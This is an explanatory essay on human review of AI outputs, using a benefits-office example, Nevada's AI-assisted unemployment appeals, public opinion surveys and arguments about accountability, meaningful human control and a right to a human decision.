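# Human review of AI outputs: why people want it, whether it works, and who should do it

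## What does it mean to have a human in the loop?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system has a human in the loop when its output takes effect only after a person has acted on it. For example, a radiologist signs a report that software drafted, or an official approves a decision that software recommended. Human oversight is a wider term for all the work that an organisation assigns to people to monitor an AI system and intervene in it, from checking one output to auditing the whole system. An organisation can audit a system closely without putting anyone in the loop, or have a clerk click "approve" on every output without anyone reviewing how the system has performed over the year.

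### One claim through a benefits office

Suppose an office decides claims for unemployment benefit. A warehouse worker who has left his job sends in a form. The office adds payslips, a letter from the employer, notes of two phone calls and a letter from his doctor, bringing the file to forty pages. An AI system processes the file and produces a single page that summarizes it and recommends refusing the claim, on the grounds that he left by choice.

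Before anything happens to the claim, the page goes to a caseworker. She is the reviewer, the person who confirms or corrects single AI outputs. She can confirm the page as it stands, correct part of it and keep the rest, or override the recommendation with her own decision. For example, she might correct the claimant's wage for his last month but keep the refusal because it would follow either way. The office records the decision and writes to the claimant, who may appeal. A careful office also records what the AI system recommended, because otherwise it can't work out how often its caseworkers changed anything or whether they were right to.

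Nevada has built something close to this. According to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), the state began working with Google in September 2023 to clear a backlog of unemployment benefit appeals. The state holds each hearing by video, and the AI system compares the transcript with earlier cases and with state and federal law, then recommends a decision. An appeals referee verifies the findings and the sections of law. State officials told Gizmodo, in *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*, that the time a referee takes to write a determination would fall from several hours to five minutes in some cases. That forecast didn't cover how long the referee would spend on the evidence. Junggab Son, a computer scientist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, told The Nevada Independent that reviewers could trust the system's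 decision too much. By March 2026, the state was rolling out the tool after disappointing accuracy had delayed it, according to Arab Times's *Nevada to use AI for unemployment appeals, some lawmakers skeptical* (2026).

### How a reviewer can fail

A caseworker reviewing AI outputs can approve a wrong output or change a correct one into a wrong one. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that she corrects. The false-override rate is the share of correct outputs that she makes wrong.

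Some invented figures show why both matter. Suppose the office handles 1,000 claims and the AI system gets 100 of them wrong. The caseworkers put 60 of those 100 right, a catch rate of 60%. They also turn 18 of the 900 right recommendations into wrong decisions, a false-override rate of 2%. The office ends up with 40 + 18 = 58 wrong decisions, where it would have had 100 without the check. In general, if *e* is the AI system's error rate, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false-override rate, the share of wrong decisions after review is

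*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

and review reduces errors only if *ec* is larger than (1 − *e*)*f*.

If the supplier improves the system until it gets only 20 claims in 1,000 wrong, and the caseworkers perform as before, they catch 12 errors and introduce about 20 new ones. The office would have made fewer errors by sending out the recommendations without review. In practice, the rates at which caseworkers catch and introduce errors would probably change as the system improved, though not necessarily for the better. This calculation also counts all wrong decisions equally, although a wrongful refusal can leave a claimant without a home, while a small overpayment usually means only that the office has to send a letter.

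Omissions are also harder to notice than wrong statements. If the summary gives the claimant's last monthly wage as $2,140 and the payslip shows $1,240, the caseworker can find the error by comparing the two. But suppose the doctor's letter, on page 31 of the file, advised him to stop heavy lifting, and the office's rules treat leaving on medical advice as good cause. If the summary omits the letter, every sentence in it may be true while the recommendation is wrong, and nothing in it directs the caseworker to page 31. She can find the letter only by going through the file, which is the work the summary was supposed to save her.

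### Approving, watching and hearing appeals

People use the phrase "human in the loop" loosely, for almost any arrangement that involves a person. More precise terms come from the debate over robotic weapons. In *Losing Humanity* (2012), Human Rights Watch described a human as *in* the loop if a weapon can select a target and fire only on a person's command, *on* the loop if the weapon acts by itself under the supervision of an operator who can override it, and *out of* the loop if the weapon acts without any human input.

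In the benefits office, the caseworker is in the loop because each claim waits until she acts. She would be on the loop if she monitored the recommendations and they went out automatically at five o'clock unless she stopped them. An office can also mix the two by routing, which means deciding which cases go to a person and which the AI system settles alone. For example, it might pay clear awards at once and send every proposed refusal to a caseworker.

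A human on the loop may have very little control. *Losing Humanity* quotes the military analyst Peter Singer on a system that shoots down incoming rockets and gives its operator about half a second to veto it. Human Rights Watch therefore counted a weapon as fully autonomous if human supervision was limited enough, whatever its label. A human whose approval is required may also do very little. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) objects that the phrase "human in the loop" sets no minimum for what the person must do, so a caseworker who clicks "confirm" after four seconds still counts. Lawyers use a test called meaningful human involvement to distinguish a real human decision from a rubber stamp.

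DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, also objects that whether a person is in the loop or on it depends on which process is meant. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop for driving the car but on the loop for keeping speed and distance. Similarly, the caseworker is in the loop for the decision on the claim, but she has no part in the earlier step, when the AI system selected which of the forty pages to use in the summary and left out the doctor's letter. DiNapoli concludes that the US Department of Defense should stop using the phrase. It still works for an office with one clear decision per claim, provided somebody states which step the person controls.

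The person who hears appeals is not in the loop, because by then the refusal has taken effect and payments have stopped or never started. An appeal also happens only if the claimant objects. A claimant who never saw the summary that left out his doctor's letter may not know what to object to, and one who received an award by mistake is unlikely to report it. So appeals can correct some wrongful refusals but will seldom correct wrongful awards. An appeal is not always a fresh review by a human. In Nevada, the AI system drafts the appeal decision, and the referee is the human in that loop.

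### Where the idea comes from

In control engineering, a loop is a cycle in which a device measures something, compares it with a target, acts and measures again. By 1965 a review for NASA, which DiNapoli cites, was classifying control systems by whether they contained "a human in the loop". Aviation and the process industries then automated more of the cycle and kept people on to supervise it. The classic account of how this affects the supervisor is *Ironies of Automation*, by Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London. She argued that designers automate because they think operators are unreliable, then leave them the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. These are mostly watching for faults and taking over when one occurs. Even a motivated person can pay close attention to a display where little happens for only about half an hour, and taking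 over requires more skill than usual from someone who now gets less practice. Operators must also judge whether the computer is working properly, even though it was installed because it does the job better than they do. They cannot follow its calculations in real time, so they can only check whether the results look acceptable, and if human judgement was not good enough to begin with, it is unclear why theirs should override the computer's. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". She added that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

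Weapons policy adopted the phrase to express a moral demand that a person should authorise the use of force. Official texts use it less than speeches do. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) had to match "in", "on" and "out of" the loop to the Pentagon's categories of semi-autonomous, human-supervised autonomous and autonomous weapons. Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote that policy, points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that the words "human in the loop" do not appear in it. The policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgement" over the use of force, which a commander can exercise before launch, although US nuclear policy does use the phrase "human in the loop". In machine learning, the phrase came to mean that people label data and correct outputs so that a model can learn from them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026),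 in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that these meanings have now merged, so that one person must prevent harm, authorise actions and supply training material. A caseworker can easily end up doing all three. If the supplier trains the next version on her decisions, each wrong refusal she confirms will be treated as a correct example.

### Oversight beyond the single output

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest recent attempt to clarify the term. Twenty researchers from computer science, psychology, law and neighbouring fields wrote it, partly in response to the European Union's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The paper defines human oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when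 professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it. "Deliberate" means that somebody has assigned the work and trained people for it, so a caseworker who happens to notice something odd does not count. Oversight succeeds to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe, so having a reviewer is not enough by itself.

The framework has two layers. The task layer covers the work of deciding claims, including the AI system, the people who use it and the office's rules and deadlines. The oversight layer covers the people who watch over that work, their tools and the organisation around them. Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into real-time, systemic and compliance levels, which in the benefits office would look roughly like this.

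| Level | Who | What they look at | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Caseworker | One claim: summary, recommendation, file | Confirm, correct or override; report a suspected pattern |
| Systemic | Technical team | Results over thousands of claims, such as refusal rates by group | Retrain or redesign the system, change how caseworkers use it |
| Compliance | Compliance officer | Reports and complaints, set against legal duties | Demand a fix, stop the system |

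They tried their template on four cases themselves, and one of these, on hiring, shows why the first row is not enough. An AI system scores recorded job interviews from 0 to 100. Poor audio causes transcription errors, especially when English is not the applicant's first language, and these can lower the score. A hiring manager looking at one applicant may get a warning about the audio and set the score aside, but only someone who compares many applicants can see whether the system marks down a whole group. Using the template on this case also revealed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the job to the other. The exercise shows that people can use the template, but it does not test whether oversight arranged this way reduces harm.

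System-level oversight means examining how an AI system performs over many cases, or whether anyone should use it at all. People other than staff can do this work. Public participation means any organized way for people outside government, industry and the professions to influence how AI is used or overseen. One form is the citizens' jury, a small group chosen to resemble the population, which hears evidence, deliberates and makes recommendations.

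The caseworker appears in both layers. She uses the summary to get through her claims, and she is also there to catch its errors. Gaube and colleagues allow for this by treating "user" and "overseer" as roles that one person can hold together. Mitchell and colleagues find this more of a problem, at least for AI agents, which carry out many steps by themselves and keep asking the user for permission. They argue that people tire and stop looking at what they approve. A caseworker has an easier job because she handles one page at a time, but her two roles still conflict if the office counts closed claims but not caught errors.

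Gaube and colleagues name three things that oversight can achieve, in rising order of difficulty. Handover means a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of what it can do, for example when the file is a stack of handwritten letters it cannot process. Bainbridge's worry about taking over applies less strongly here, because a caseworker is not facing an industrial plant running out of control, and Bainbridge thought people were impressive problem solvers when they were not short of time. But the caseworker still needs to know how to decide a claim from the file alone.

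Error detection means finding inadequate outputs and deciding whether to override them. A reviewer can only do this if the error is detectable, which is why the missing doctor's letter is much harder to catch than the wrong wage.

Synergy is the most demanding goal because it requires the person and the AI system together to do better than either would alone. In the invented example above, the pair made 58 wrong decisions and the AI system alone made 100. If the same caseworkers would have made 50 without the system, the office has error detection but no synergy. Bainbridge's "impossible task" applies here too, since a caseworker who is less accurate overall than the system seems poorly placed to overrule it. She may still have grounds to do so if she has information it lacks, such as what the claimant told her on the phone, or if she makes mistakes on different cases. Without such an advantage,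 checking can add work without improving decisions. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which computer support made overall performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

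## Why do people want a human to confirm or correct AI outputs?

Few people in the United States or Britain want an AI system to make an important decision about them by itself. Opinion researchers know much less about what people want instead. People who want no AI involved, people who want a human to check its advice and people who want a way to appeal will all say no to AI deciding alone. The reasons people give for wanting a human involved also go beyond catching errors, so a benefits office could catch most errors and still not give claimants what they want.

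### How many people want it

Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a July 2026 survey of 5,154 US adults on what part AI should play in hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for a medical procedure. For each decision, fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final call without human supervision, but between 45% and 54% wanted no AI involvement at all. For hiring, 34% would let AI assist without making the final call, and for parole, 26% would. More Americans would therefore keep AI out of these two decisions than would accept it with a human in the loop, so the low support for unsupervised AI should not be read as support for human review.

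A market research company recruited the respondents online to fill quotas for age, gender, race, ethnicity and region, rather than at random. The researchers then reweighted the answers to match the population, which corrects for things like education but not for other differences between people who take online surveys and people who don't. Those who take them may well be more comfortable with technology than average, in which case the survey understates the resistance. Unfamiliarity with AI doesn't explain much of the unease, since 48% of daily AI users described themselves as worried about AI, compared with half of all adults.

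The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* asked UK residents about benefits directly. In October and November 2024, 3,513 people responded out of 5,650 invited from a randomly recruited panel. Interviewers phoned 222 of the respondents, mostly people who don't use the internet or prefer the phone. This is a better sample than the American one. The survey found that 63% were uncomfortable with AI systems making decisions that affect their lives, with slightly higher figures among people on low incomes (68%) and people with few digital skills (69%).

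AI that assesses eligibility for welfare benefits concerned 59% of respondents overall and 71% of Black respondents. The overall figure was 44% two years earlier, but that survey left out Northern Ireland, and the institute treats the comparison as indicative only. Just 18% of the public had heard of AI being used this way, so most respondents were reacting to a description rather than to something that had happened to them.

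Other survey questions produce higher percentages. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, cites a 2024 government survey in its *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026). In that survey, 91% of adults had concerns about computers making important decisions without human input. But people can have concerns about a use of AI and still think it is beneficial. In the Ada Lovelace survey, 86% thought AI that assesses cancer risk from a scan was beneficial, and 64% still picked over-reliance on it as a worry.

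The consulting firm EY, which advises companies on AI, surveyed more than 18,000 people in 23 markets for *As AI moves from advice to authority, who defines its limits?* (2026). Seven in ten agreed that human oversight remains essential. Respondents could agree without giving anything up, and the statement doesn't specify what the human would do.

### A check on every case, or a right of appeal?

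"A human" can mean a caseworker who reviews each claim before the office decides it, or an official who reviews only the few that people dispute. The surveys seldom distinguish the two.

The Ada Lovelace Institute asked people what would make them more comfortable with AI and let them choose as many answers as they liked. The most common answer was laws and regulation (72%), followed by procedures for appealing AI decisions (65%) and information on how the system reached its decision (61%). *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, by NatCen, which did the fieldwork, describes the second answer as being able to appeal "to a human", but the institute's own report doesn't include those words. Either way, an appeal comes after the decision has taken effect, so the 65% doesn't measure how many people want a human in the loop. Because respondents could choose every answer,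 it also doesn't show whether they would prefer an appeal to a check beforehand.

The polling company YouGov came closer to asking about a check on every case. In December 2025 it asked 1,187 UK adults which things on a list they would not trust AI to do under any circumstances, and 72% picked acting on their behalf without prior approval for each action. But this approval would come from the users themselves, as when an AI assistant asks before it buys a train ticket. The result therefore doesn't show whether people want an official to check each decision AI makes about them, such as the refusal of a benefits claim.

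CENTRIC (2025), a research centre at Sheffield Hallam University, consulted more than 10,000 people across the UK about police use of AI. According to the university, 54.9% trust the police to use AI in decision support and 36.0% trust AI to make policing decisions independently. The 19-point gap doesn't reliably measure how much people value a human decision-maker, because the first question is about trust in the police and the second is about trust in AI. Someone who dislikes the police could answer no to the first question regardless of their view of AI.

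Small changes in wording matter a lot here. In a chart in EY's *How a license to lead can transform human potential* (2025), 45% of respondents are comfortable with AI that would "help process legal or court cases", but the report's text describes them as comfortable with AI making legal decisions. A clerk who sorts case files helps process cases without deciding them.

Some people may first want to know whether AI was used. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults. In the survey, 72% thought it extremely or very important that a doctor or other provider tell them about any use of AI in their care, and 81% said a provider should tell them if AI is used for diagnosis. While 63% wanted more say over whether AI is used in their care, 46% didn't know whether it ever had been.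 Pew didn't ask whether a person should check the AI's work, but the answers are relevant to appeals because a patient or claimant who doesn't know that AI was involved has no reason to ask for a human review.

None of these pollsters asked people to choose between a check before every decision and an appeal afterwards, or told them the drawbacks of either. In the benefits office, the caseworker's check can help a claimant who would never appeal, while an appeal lets the warehouse worker bring up the doctor's letter that everyone else missed. If checking every claim delayed payments by three weeks, some claimants might well prefer a quick automatic decision and a good appeal, but these surveys don't show how many.

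### The reasons people give

Group discussions bring out people's reasons better than polls do, though they can't show how common each reason is. Thinks Insight & Strategy's *Public perceptions of foundation models* (2023) reports on six online groups of about seven people each, run for the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. Foundation models are large AI models that can be used for many tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT, which was then about six months old. Of the seven possible public-sector uses they discussed, participants were least comfortable with AI that advises call-centre staff who deal with social security claimants, a use close to the benefits office. The models have improved enormously since, but several of the participants' reasons don't depend on how good the models are.

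Participants worried most about errors. They tolerated them more easily in traffic planning than in social security, because a social security mistake falls on one person, who might be told wrongly that he can't receive benefits that month. One participant wanted "a human safety net". Participants also saw that AI saves no time if checking an output takes as long as doing the work. Someone who worked in education doubted that AI marking would be any quicker once the teacher had set it up and reviewed the marks.

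Members of the public reasoned in much the same way in later workshops on policing. Science & Technology in Policing's *AI in Policing Public Dialogue Publication* summarises these workshops, in which 58 people heard from experts on AI and policing. The participants thought AI could reduce human error but seemed bound to make errors of its own, and they expected officers to review its output before deciding what to do.

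How much checking people want for this reason should depend on how accurate they think the AI is. In the Ada Lovelace survey, 46% thought AI would be more accurate than a doctor at predicting cancer risk, but only 23% thought it would be more accurate than welfare officers at determining eligibility for benefits. If the public came to believe that AI was more accurate at that too, some of the demand for a check would presumably fade.

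A second worry is that the system will miss what is particular about a case. For welfare eligibility, 60% of the Ada Lovelace sample were concerned that AI would fail to account for individual differences, which tied with over-reliance on technology as the most common concern. Participants in the 2023 groups said that a doctor can see and feel a symptom, while a model has only a description of it, and that a teacher knows the child whose homework she marks. The worry is partly that the system lacks information a person has. A caseworker may have heard the claimant describe his back pain on the phone, but the AI system can use that too if she put a note of the call in the file. The argument therefore supports review by a caseworker who has dealt with the claimant much more than review by one who sees only a one-page summary, since she has less information about his case than the system does.

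People also want someone to answer for the decision. The 2023 participants did not believe a model could be accountable for its outputs, because it couldn't explain why it had produced them. They wanted a person who could explain the decision if questioned and take the blame if it was wrong. Some feared that AI marking would leave it unclear who was responsible for a pupil's grade, which would confuse any appeal. AI systems now readily give reasons for what they recommend, but those may not be the reasons that produced the recommendation, and the system can't be disciplined or sued. A caseworker who confirmed the refusal after four seconds has her name on it but can't explain it, so accountability requires a reviewer who has understood the decision.

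People want to be heard, whatever the result. Participants thought that a call about social security requires empathy as well as correct information, because people call when they have problems, and one spoke of "the coldness of it all". In the policing workshops, people thought AI was too limited to replicate human nuance and empathy. Reviewing AI outputs does very little to meet this wish, because the caseworker can confirm or correct the page without speaking to the claimant. An office would do more by using the time saved on summaries to phone people before refusing their claims, and a good appeal hearing might do more too.

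Finally, people fear that staff will lose their skills. One participant thought call-centre staff would rely on the computer's answers and stop wanting to learn the job. Others added that professionals who no longer do the routine work become less able to judge the model's outputs, and then rely on it more. Bainbridge made a similar argument about plant operators forty years earlier. Public sector workers worried less. They were under pressure, welcomed anything that saved time, and didn't expect to lose jobs that were already hard to fill.

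The fear that people will lose their skills is an awkward reason for wanting a reviewer, because the reviewer's skills are the ones at risk. To address this fear, the office would have to give the caseworker some claims with no AI output.

Whether a human decision has value even when it is no more accurate than an AI's is a question for moral philosophy as much as for polling. But the reasons people give show that the public wants several different things from human involvement, and checking outputs provides only some of them.

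### Accuracy or explanation

An explanation helps with two of these wishes because it lets somebody find the error and somebody answer for it. But requiring explanations may mean using less accurate AI, because the most accurate systems have often been the hardest to explain. Two UK studies asked members of the public whether they would give up accuracy or explanations, and the answers seem to conflict.

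The first was by van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*. In February 2019 they organised two citizens' juries, one in Manchester and one in Coventry. Each had 18 members, broadly matched to the population of England, who met for five days and received £500. The jurors heard expert witnesses, then considered four situations: diagnosing a stroke, matching donated kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants, and a criminal justice decision that turned on whether someone would reoffend. In each they chose between three automated systems:

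- System A follows written rules. It is less accurate than a human expert and can explain its decisions fully.
- System B is a random forest, which combines many simple decision trees. It matches a human expert and can show which factors mattered, but not how.
- System C uses deep learning. It is more accurate than a human expert and gives no explanation.

The two juries together voted as follows.

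| Situation | A: full explanation | B: partial explanation | C: most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Kidney transplant | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

On kidney transplants, one group wrote, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won." Jurors saw recruitment differently. They didn't think there was necessarily one best person for a job, so accuracy mattered less, and a rejected applicant could use feedback to do better next time. In criminal justice, they doubted that AI could judge something as abstract as a person's potential to reoffend. They also valued an explanation as the start of a conversation between the officer and the offender.

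The second study is the Ada Lovelace survey. The institute first told respondents that many AI systems aim to decide faster and more accurately than a human can, but that it may not always be possible to explain how. 62% of respondents thought an explanation should always accompany a decision, and only 8% thought accuracy mattered more than an explanation. The British public thus seemed to reject what large majorities of the jurors chose for stroke and kidney patients.

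Participants in the two studies answered different questions, though. Survey respondents were asked about AI decisions in general, while the jurors considered a particular patient or applicant and knew how much accuracy would be lost with each explanation. Survey respondents could also say that humans should always make the decision and be able to explain it. The institute reports that 37% chose this (NatCen gives 31%), and it was the most popular answer among people aged 55 and over. The jurors had no such option, because all three systems were automated. People also tend to favour explanation when it seems to involve no loss of accuracy. Van der Veer and colleagues cite a survey of 170 physicians in which 88% preferred explainable AI, but nobody had asked those physicians to accept more errors in return.

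The juries also have weaknesses. The organisers invented the accuracy levels to make the choices clear. In the medical situations, witnesses included a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity, whereas in the other two they were people who would use the system, such as recruitment staff. Hearing from a kidney patient may have made jurors care more about accuracy. The recruitment result also differed between juries, with 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors choosing System B and the Manchester jurors splitting equally among the three systems.

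The 2023 focus groups suggest one way to reconcile the findings. Participants didn't mind a lack of explanation when the model was accurate, but thought the lack made matters worse when the model was wrong. People can do without an explanation when they believe the system is right, as most jurors did for strokes, but want the means to challenge it when they are thinking about AI in general and expect it to make mistakes.

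Neither study asked about this trade-off for benefits, but the jurors' reasons suggest that people would favour explanation there. A patient who doesn't get a kidney can't do much with the reason, but if the office tells the warehouse worker that it refused his claim because he left by choice, he can reply that his doctor told him to stop lifting. Van der Veer and colleagues concluded that policymakers should set rules on explanation separately for each field, which seems right on this evidence.

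### What people do when the output is their own

People want a human to check AI outputs, but most don't report doing so themselves. The Decoder's *Americans are among the least likely to review or edit AI-generated output* reports figures from EY's 2025 survey of 15,060 people in 15 countries. Overall, 31% said they review AI-generated text, images or translations, and 19% said they edit them. The shares were 24% and 14% in the United States, 25% and 13% in the UK, and 40% and 32% in China.

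These are shares of people, not outputs, so the 31% could include both someone who reads every AI draft closely and someone who did so once. EY also found that 82% of its respondents had knowingly used AI in the previous six months. If the 31% is a share of all respondents, and everyone who reviews is a user, then about 38% of users review AI outputs. A low editing rate is also not a problem if the drafts were good. However, *Almost half of workers that use AI on the job don't trust it* (Desmarais, 2025) describes a separate survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG. Most employees in that survey also admitted that they don't fact-check AI results before using them at work.

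Employers give a more favourable account. In government research cited by the ICO, 84% of UK organisations that have adopted AI said they check its outputs, and 67% reported significant checking. Both accounts can be true, because an organisation can require checks that many of its employees skip.

People who want AI outputs checked but don't check them themselves aren't necessarily hypocritical. Someone who lets AI draft an email saves time by not checking it and can usually fix a mistake, whereas a claimant wants someone else to spend time checking a decision that he can't easily undo. EY's 2026 survey is consistent with this. In the previous six months, 16% of people had used AI that acted for them without intervention. When asked about future uses, 36% would let AI redeem loyalty offers or discounts by itself, but only 14% would let it make investment decisions. For investment decisions,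 53% wanted it as an assistant and 33% didn't want it at all. Insurance-Canada.ca's *Canadians say they’re cautious about AI* (2026), which presents EY's results for Canada, reports that Canadians are most comfortable with AI acting alone where a decision is easy to review, reverse or correct.

The figures are more worrying when applied to reviewers. The caseworker uses AI output at work, and most employees who do so say they don't check it. An office can't assume that she will check carefully because the public wants her to, or even because she would want her own claim checked that way.

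*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports the best-known experiments on when people turn away from algorithms. In several of them, participants bet on either a statistical model or a human forecaster, for example to predict how well business school applicants would do as students. Those who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to bet on it than those who hadn't, even when they had seen it outperform the human. Participants seemed to forgive a person's mistakes more readily than a model's. The public might react the same way after hearing about one scandalous refusal by an AI system, and demand human decisions even where humans make more mistakes.

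But people sometimes prefer algorithms. In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked people to make an estimate, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, then gave them advice and let them revise their estimate. People moved further towards the same advice when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from other people. They had not seen the algorithm fail, and nothing in their own lives depended on the answer. People who made forecasts for a living gave the algorithm's advice less weight than ordinary people did, and were less accurate as a result.

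People are also concerned about individual circumstances when the decision is about themselves. *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2019) found that people were less willing to use medical care from a computer than from a human provider because they believed a computer would overlook what was unique about them. The resistance disappeared when the AI only supported a human provider who made the decision. This is the closest thing to experimental evidence that a human in the loop gives people what they want, but the participants judged a description of such care and never learned how closely the human had reviewed the AI's output.

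In a 2018 follow-up experiment, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked participants to forecast students' test scores using either a statistical model or their own judgement. Many more chose the model if they could adjust its forecasts, and how much they could adjust them made little difference. These participants made the adjustments themselves, whereas a claimant has to rely on a caseworker. But if the public feels the same way about reviewers, even a reviewer with very little power to change anything could reassure people. An office that measured its success by public confidence would then have no reason to give the reviewer more power.

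## Is a human decision worth having for its own sake?

People who defend human review often don't separate two arguments. The first is that a person who checks an AI output improves the decision, which can be measured. The second is that an office owes each claimant a decision by a person, even if the person improves nothing. To consider the second argument alone, suppose the benefits office could do without its caseworkers and still get exactly the same claims right and wrong. The warehouse worker would be refused either way. Would he lose anything if no person made the decision?

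*A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) argues that someone who is denied a human decision loses nothing that would justify a general right to one. Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, notes that people choose the goal, training data and inputs of every automated decision system, so every machine decision already involves human judgement. The right therefore adds something only if it requires a person to exercise judgement after the system has classified the individual, as a caseworker would. Huq limits his argument to decisions that the state makes in large numbers, with enough past data for good predictions, and he counts welfare among them. He would keep machines out of decisions that call for moral judgement.

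### Somebody has to answer for it

A refusal can leave a man unable to pay his rent, so he can fairly demand that somebody justify it and accept blame if it was wrong. Participants in the 2023 UK focus groups recognised that an AI system can't accept blame. A person therefore has to answer for the decision, but doesn't have to make it, because the head of an office can answer for thousands of decisions she never saw.

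The demand for "meaningful human control" began in the debate over robotic weapons. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the Delft philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions that a person's relation to a decision must meet to count as such control. They adapt these from a theory of when people are responsible for their own actions, which requires that the process behind an action respond to reasons and be the person's own. Someone acting from a phobia fails the first condition, and someone who has been brainwashed fails the second.

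The first condition for a system is tracking, which means that its output would change if the relevant human reasons, or the facts that bear on them, changed. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of software that sorted photographs of wolves and huskies correctly, but only by detecting snow in the background. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. In the benefits office, a relevant reason is the rule that leaving on medical advice counts as good cause. If the summary leaves out doctors' letters and the caseworker reads only the summary, the office will refuse the warehouse worker whether or not his file contains one, so the decision doesn't track that reason even though a person signed it.

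The second condition is tracing. At least one person who designs or uses the system must understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and the same person must understand that others can rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' responsibility, and commanders who accept the responsibility but overrate the weapon. The same thing could easily happen in an office. The supplier's engineers know that the system sometimes skips scanned letters but assume that the office checks for them, while the caseworker knows her name is on the decision but assumes that the summary is complete.

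Neither condition requires a caseworker to confirm every claim. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a person can control an outcome from a distance, through earlier choices about where and how to use a system. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on drone swarms in emergencies, similarly argues that people should control the mission's purpose, its limits and any morally significant classifications, rather than each drone's movements. Accountability is thus a good reason to have somebody who understands the system and knows they will answer for it, but a much weaker reason to have somebody approve each output.

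### When the reviewer takes the blame

Putting a person in the loop can make accountability worse. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator protects the technology instead of a person, because they get blamed for a failure they had little control over.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving control to pilots who had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft. They raised the nose when they should have lowered it. The controls didn't show either pilot what the other was doing, and when one of them did lower the nose, the stall warning came back on. Airbus already knew the sensors could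 ice up and had started to replace them, but American news reports concentrated on the pilots. The autopilot had behaved as its certification required, so the pilots were the only part of the system that could officially have failed.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the idea to a medical chatbot that recommends drugs a patient shouldn't take together. The hospital blames the nurse, whose job is now to check the chatbot, for missing the mistake.

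Whether the caseworker is in the same position depends on the error. If the summary misstates the claimant's wage and she has the payslip and time to compare them, she has real control and it is fair to blame her. If the summary omits the doctor's letter on page 31 and the office allows her five minutes for forty pages, she is in a moral crumple zone. The office can say at a disciplinary meeting that she could in theory have found the letter, even though it set the time limit and the supplier built the summary. But if nobody scanned the letter, she couldn't have known about it, and blame would probably go elsewhere. Elish describes a similar case, the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s while its display indicated that it had delivered nothing. The technicians had no way to see the fault, and blame fell on the manufacturer. The reviewer seems most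 exposed to blame when she has a little control, enough for others to say that she should have done better.

Elish chose her cases to illustrate an idea, and she studied public perceptions of blame rather than court judgments, so her cases don't show how often this happens. They do undermine the view that a named reviewer is enough for accountability. An office can reduce the problem by recording what the caseworker could see when she approved a decision, as *Crisis Governance at the Joints* suggests. The consequences of disagreeing matter too. Under Nevada's plan for unemployment appeals, which AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) discusses, a referee who agrees with the AI system signs the decision. If the referee disagrees and revises it, the department investigates the discrepancy. The investigation may expose faults in the system, but a referee can avoid it by agreeing.

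### Reasons that no form foresaw

Huq takes his hardest case from a book by the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, failed an automated background check and was refused federal housing assistance. One person then looked into the result and found that the system had flagged her by mistake. More generally, a person can recognise a good reason they have never met before, while a form collects only the information its designers expected to matter.

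Huq replies that if the law lists the facts that count, a new kind of reason can't change the result. If the system lacks a relevant fact, he thinks it is better to add that fact for everyone than to correct decisions one at a time. He also argues that people with bad claims will offer reasons too, that a reviewer can't easily tell who is honest, and that discretion allows inconsistency and prejudice. After the US Supreme Court freed federal judges from binding sentencing guidelines in 2005, differences between judges rose sharply, nearly doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew as well.

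The last reply is the most serious, since a caseworker who can act on an unexpected reason can also act on a dislike. A well-tested system might well treat similar cases more consistently. But consistency is worth little if the system ignores relevant facts, such as by disregarding every injured worker's doctor's letter.

Huq's point about lists of facts is weaker for this office, because "good cause" is an open standard. He answers that thousands of routine decisions turn such standards into detailed rules that cover almost every case. But someone will still have a reason those rules don't cover, and improving the system next year won't help him pay this month's rent. Huq accepts that some such mistakes will happen. He points out that criminal courts also tolerate some wrongful convictions, and he thinks the question is whether the system was flawed, not whether it made a mistake about Taylor.

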